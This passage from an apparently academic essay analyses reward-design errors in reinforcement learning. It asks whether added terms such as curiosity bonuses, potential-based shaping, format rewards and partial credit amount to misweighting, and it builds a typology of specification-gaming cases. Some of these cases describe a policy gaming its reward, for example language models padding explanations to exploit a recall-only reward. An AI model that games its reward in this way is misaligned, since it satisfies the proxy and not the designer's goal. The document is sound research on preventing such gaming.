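One reason to treat added terms as a separate type of error is that the designer never meant them to describe the goal. In the traffic example, emissions matter in themselves, so setting the weight on acceleration to zero would be a new mistake. A curiosity bonus can go to zero once the learner has explored its environment, and the reward is then exactly right. Marklund and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's textbook advice against putting knowledge about how to reach a goal into the reward.

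The learner receives only the sum of the reward terms, so the designer's intention for each term makes no difference to training. The intention does determine which repairs are acceptable, but it isn't always clear. DeepSeek's reward for consistent language, for example, looks at least partly like a goal, because people prefer reasoning they can read.

A novelty bonus also differs from a misweighted term because it changes with the learner's experience, whereas misweighting assumes a fixed quantity multiplied by a weight. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, shrinks a hundredfold between the first visit and the ten-thousandth. This shifts the balance between the bonus and the task reward even if the weight stays the same.

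Lidayan and colleagues supply the best reply, although they don't discuss this classification. If the state includes the learner's history, the bonus is a fixed function again and its weight has the usual meaning. But a policy in this enlarged problem is a learning algorithm, so the bound applies to the return over the course of learning, not to the quality of the final policy. The two can differ even without a bonus. As Lidayan and colleagues note, the algorithm with the highest expected return over learning explores only when exploring is expected to raise that return, so it may never find the best policy for the environment.

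Their typology also includes two errors that can be correctly described as wrong weights, though that description doesn't explain them. A bonus for surprise, meant to attract the learner to new information, can trap it at a noisy television. A penalty for surprise, meant to keep the learner away from dangerous situations, can leave it staring at a blank wall. The true weight on surprise is zero in both cases, consistent with the reduction. But to fix either term without losing its benefit, a designer has to know whether surprise was meant to indicate useful information or danger.

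Potential-based terms are even harder to fit into the reduction. A weight of 1,000 on such a term leaves the best policies unchanged, but it would be a serious error if every positive weight were an error. In the three-state example, two terms based on V*, which measures how promising each state is, have very different effects, though Marklund and colleagues don't work out this comparison. Adding a small multiple of V* to each state's reward can produce the worst possible policy. Rewarding the change in V* from one state to the next adds nothing to the long-run average at any weight, because the gains and losses cancel.

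A defender of the reduction can split an added term into a potential-based part and a remainder, and treat only the remainder as wrongly weighted. This works well for the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), where the remainder is (1 − γ)Φ(s'). But in general a term can be split in many ways, and the designer has to consider the term's form before the weight has any meaning.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an experiment that relies on the form of its added rewards. The gap between the proxy and the true reward has to be known in order to measure exactly how a remedy affects it. The learner also needs dense rewards for its position, and these are potential-based so that they don't create a second gap.

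Potential-based terms are good evidence that errors in the optimal policy depend on more than a term's weight. But the weight still matters for a learner that hasn't reached the optimal policy. In the lava maze, for example, a larger weight would have increased the immediate bonus for stepping into the lava.

GRPO's group normalisation can cancel the weight on a format reward when all the answers in a group are wrong, but it can do the same to an ordinary goal, so it is not a further argument for treating added terms as a separate type. If a designer wants answers to be correct and polite, and every answer in a group is equally correct, the weight on politeness also cancels. The effect comes from the training method, and leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation restores the weight.

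It does reveal a weakness in the reduction, which assumes that a designer's written weights determine the proportions in which the learner is trained. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, finds a comparable problem in prediction programs. A designer can weight mistakes by their severity during training, or train for accurate probabilities and apply the weights afterwards. If learning were perfect, the two methods could lead to the same decisions. In practice, training also penalizes complexity, and this penalty doesn't scale with the weights, so changing them also changes which distinctions the program learns. Gans studies predictions, not rewards for actions, so this is an analogy, but in both settings the same written weights can have different effects under different training methods.

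The last argument is that some remedies for added terms do not change their weights. Designers can penalize retreat as well as reward progress, or remove groups of failed answers from training. Annealing does change the weight, bringing it to its true value of zero, so its success is consistent with the reduction. But the learner in Montezuma's Revenge got worse once its bonus had faded out, even though the weight was then right, so the order in which it received the rewards also mattered.

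### One purpose, several errors

A middle position fits these results better than either extreme. It combines arguments from several of these works, but none of them proposes it. Added terms form a class because of their purpose: a designer could drop them without giving up any part of the goal. They don't share a single kind of error. Four familiar cases fall under all three of Pan and colleagues' types:

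| Case | What the term gets wrong | Closest type | Does the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy television | It treats surprise as useful information | Ontological | Yes, above a certain weight |
| Progress loop | It counts gains and ignores losses | Ontological | Yes, if looping is worth more than finishing |
| Format reward | It rewards good form even when the answer is wrong | Misweighting | No, if a correct answer has to be well formatted to count |
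| Partial credit | It checks only some of the requirements | Scope | No, if a full solution always earns the most |

These labels are judgements, and some cases could fit under another label. For example, surprise is a reasonable guide to new information where nothing is random, so the noisy television could also count as a scope error.

In the television and loop examples, giving the added term a low enough weight restores the original optimal policy. Even at that weight, the term can disrupt learning and keep the learner from ever reaching the goal.

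A correct answer also earns the format reward, so as long as the model could in principle give one, the format reward affects only the path that learning takes. If serious attempts rarely succeed, however, well-formatted guesses may be the best the model can currently do, even though they are far from the best policy.

Partial credit works the same way when a full solution earns the most, but not when the partial score replaces the full one. Under Arunkumar and colleagues' recall-only reward, an explanation that cited every feature scored as well as one that cited only the relevant ones, so a policy that padded its explanations could earn the highest reward.

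The bound suggests why the first two cases change the best policy more easily. A learner can collect a surprise bonus or a progress reward at every step, so B grows with the length of the episode and can reach 100 times the bonus for a single step when γ = 0.99. A language model collects a format reward or a test score once per answer, so B is no more than one such reward. This difference doesn't depend on whether the learner plays games or writes text, because a language model can also collect a process reward repeatedly if the program adds up the scores of its reasoning steps.
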